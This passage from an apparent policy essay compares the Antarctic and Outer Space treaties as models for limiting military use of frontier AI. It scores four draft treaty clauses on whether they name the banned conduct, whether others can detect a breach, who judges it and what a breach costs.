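In all four cases, the result matches whether the treaty named the activity. The two named activities have stayed banned, and the two left out have become routine or disputed. But negotiators tend to name what the main powers are already willing to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on orbital bombs, which neither needed, and left out the spy satellites that both wanted.

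Low military value is therefore the strongest explanation. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable, and that a ban may be easier before armies rely on what it covers. No army depended on Antarctica in 1959, whereas both superpowers depended on spy satellites by 1967.

But low value can't explain everything. According to CSIS, the seven countries with territorial claims in Antarctica insisted on the military ban because they feared attacks on their homelands from land they claimed but could not control. The treaty also eased a quarrel between Argentina, Chile and Britain that might have turned violent. In 1982 Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands. The fighting never entered the treaty area, although British forces captured an Argentine outpost on Thule Island, about 60 kilometers north of it. Neither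 side had much to gain by going farther south, but both kept to the ban during the war despite their overlapping claims in Antarctica.

Frontier AI today resembles orbit in 1967 more than Antarctica in 1959, because armies already use it and expect to gain from it. Inspection would also be harder than in Antarctica because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much easier than rebuilding a base. The conditions that held in Antarctica apply only to uses that armies don't yet depend on and might be glad to see their rivals give up, such as letting a model advise on launching nuclear weapons.

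### Scoring clauses A to D

Four questions help predict whether a clause would constrain anyone: does it specify the banned conduct, can others detect a breach, does someone other than the party itself judge whether a breach occurred, and does a breach have consequences? The clause's wording mostly settles the first, while the rest depend on the whole agreement. The table assumes a board of governments like the IAEA's, which can suspend a member's benefits but can't inspect secret military networks.

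| Question | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clause D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the conduct named? | No | Yes, as all military use | Yes, by task | Yes, for the laboratory's products |
| Can others see it? | No, except by judging the war itself | Partly, through contracts and insiders | Partly, through logs and insiders | Mostly, inside the laboratory |
| Does someone else decide? | Only by ruling on who is the aggressor | Yes, but often without enough evidence | Yes, but often without enough evidence | Yes, the other members |
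| Does a breach cost anything? | Little beyond the cost of breaking the UN Charter | Some, if rivals respond in kind | Some, if rivals respond in kind | Yes, loss of access |

The Antarctic Treaty would do well on the first two questions and badly on the others. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the treaty's inspectors are national teams, while the IAEA's are international. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, calls the continent "self-policing". According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, disputes go to negotiation, arbitration or, if every party to the dispute agrees, the International Court of Justice. These arrangements have been enough in Antarctica, where few states were tempted to cheat. States are much more tempted to cheat with AI, so outside decisions and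 penalties would matter more.

The consequences of a breach would depend on how powerful the offender is. Suspending a great power's rights tends to hurt the other side too. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost some of its rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after using chemical weapons. When Russia stopped allowing inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

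**Clause A** would mainly legitimize defense use. Parties would be expected to justify their conduct, but they could nearly always cite self-defense, and the clause would let them call their uses peaceful and might give them a claim to technology. The damage would probably be modest, since armies are adopting AI anyway. Drafters who can get nothing stronger could add that the clause creates no right to technology and that silence about a use doesn't imply approval. The laws of war have a precedent in the Martens clause of 1899, which kept people under the protection of general principles of law in cases the written rules didn't cover.

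If armies obeyed Clause B, it would constrain them most, because they would have to give up tools they use every day. But if a major military power signed it, the pressure to reinterpret "military" would start at once. A party might begin by declaring logistics software ordinary office equipment, much as Japan did with communications satellites.

**Clause C** has the best chance of changing what a large army does. A military lawyer could apply it to most questions without deciding whether a war was lawful, and would sometimes have to answer no. Some armies would respond by ranking targets with other software. That meets the test but might do little to help the people living near the targets. Clause C could also legitimize uses it doesn't mention, such as intelligence summaries, so it needs the same sentence about silence as clause A.

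**Clause D** does best on all four questions but restricts the least, because nearly all military AI would continue outside the laboratory. The members' leaders could also present the laboratory as proof of their commitment to peaceful AI while their armies used commercial models to choose targets. This would be close to the ethics-washing that Lamberth and Scharre describe.
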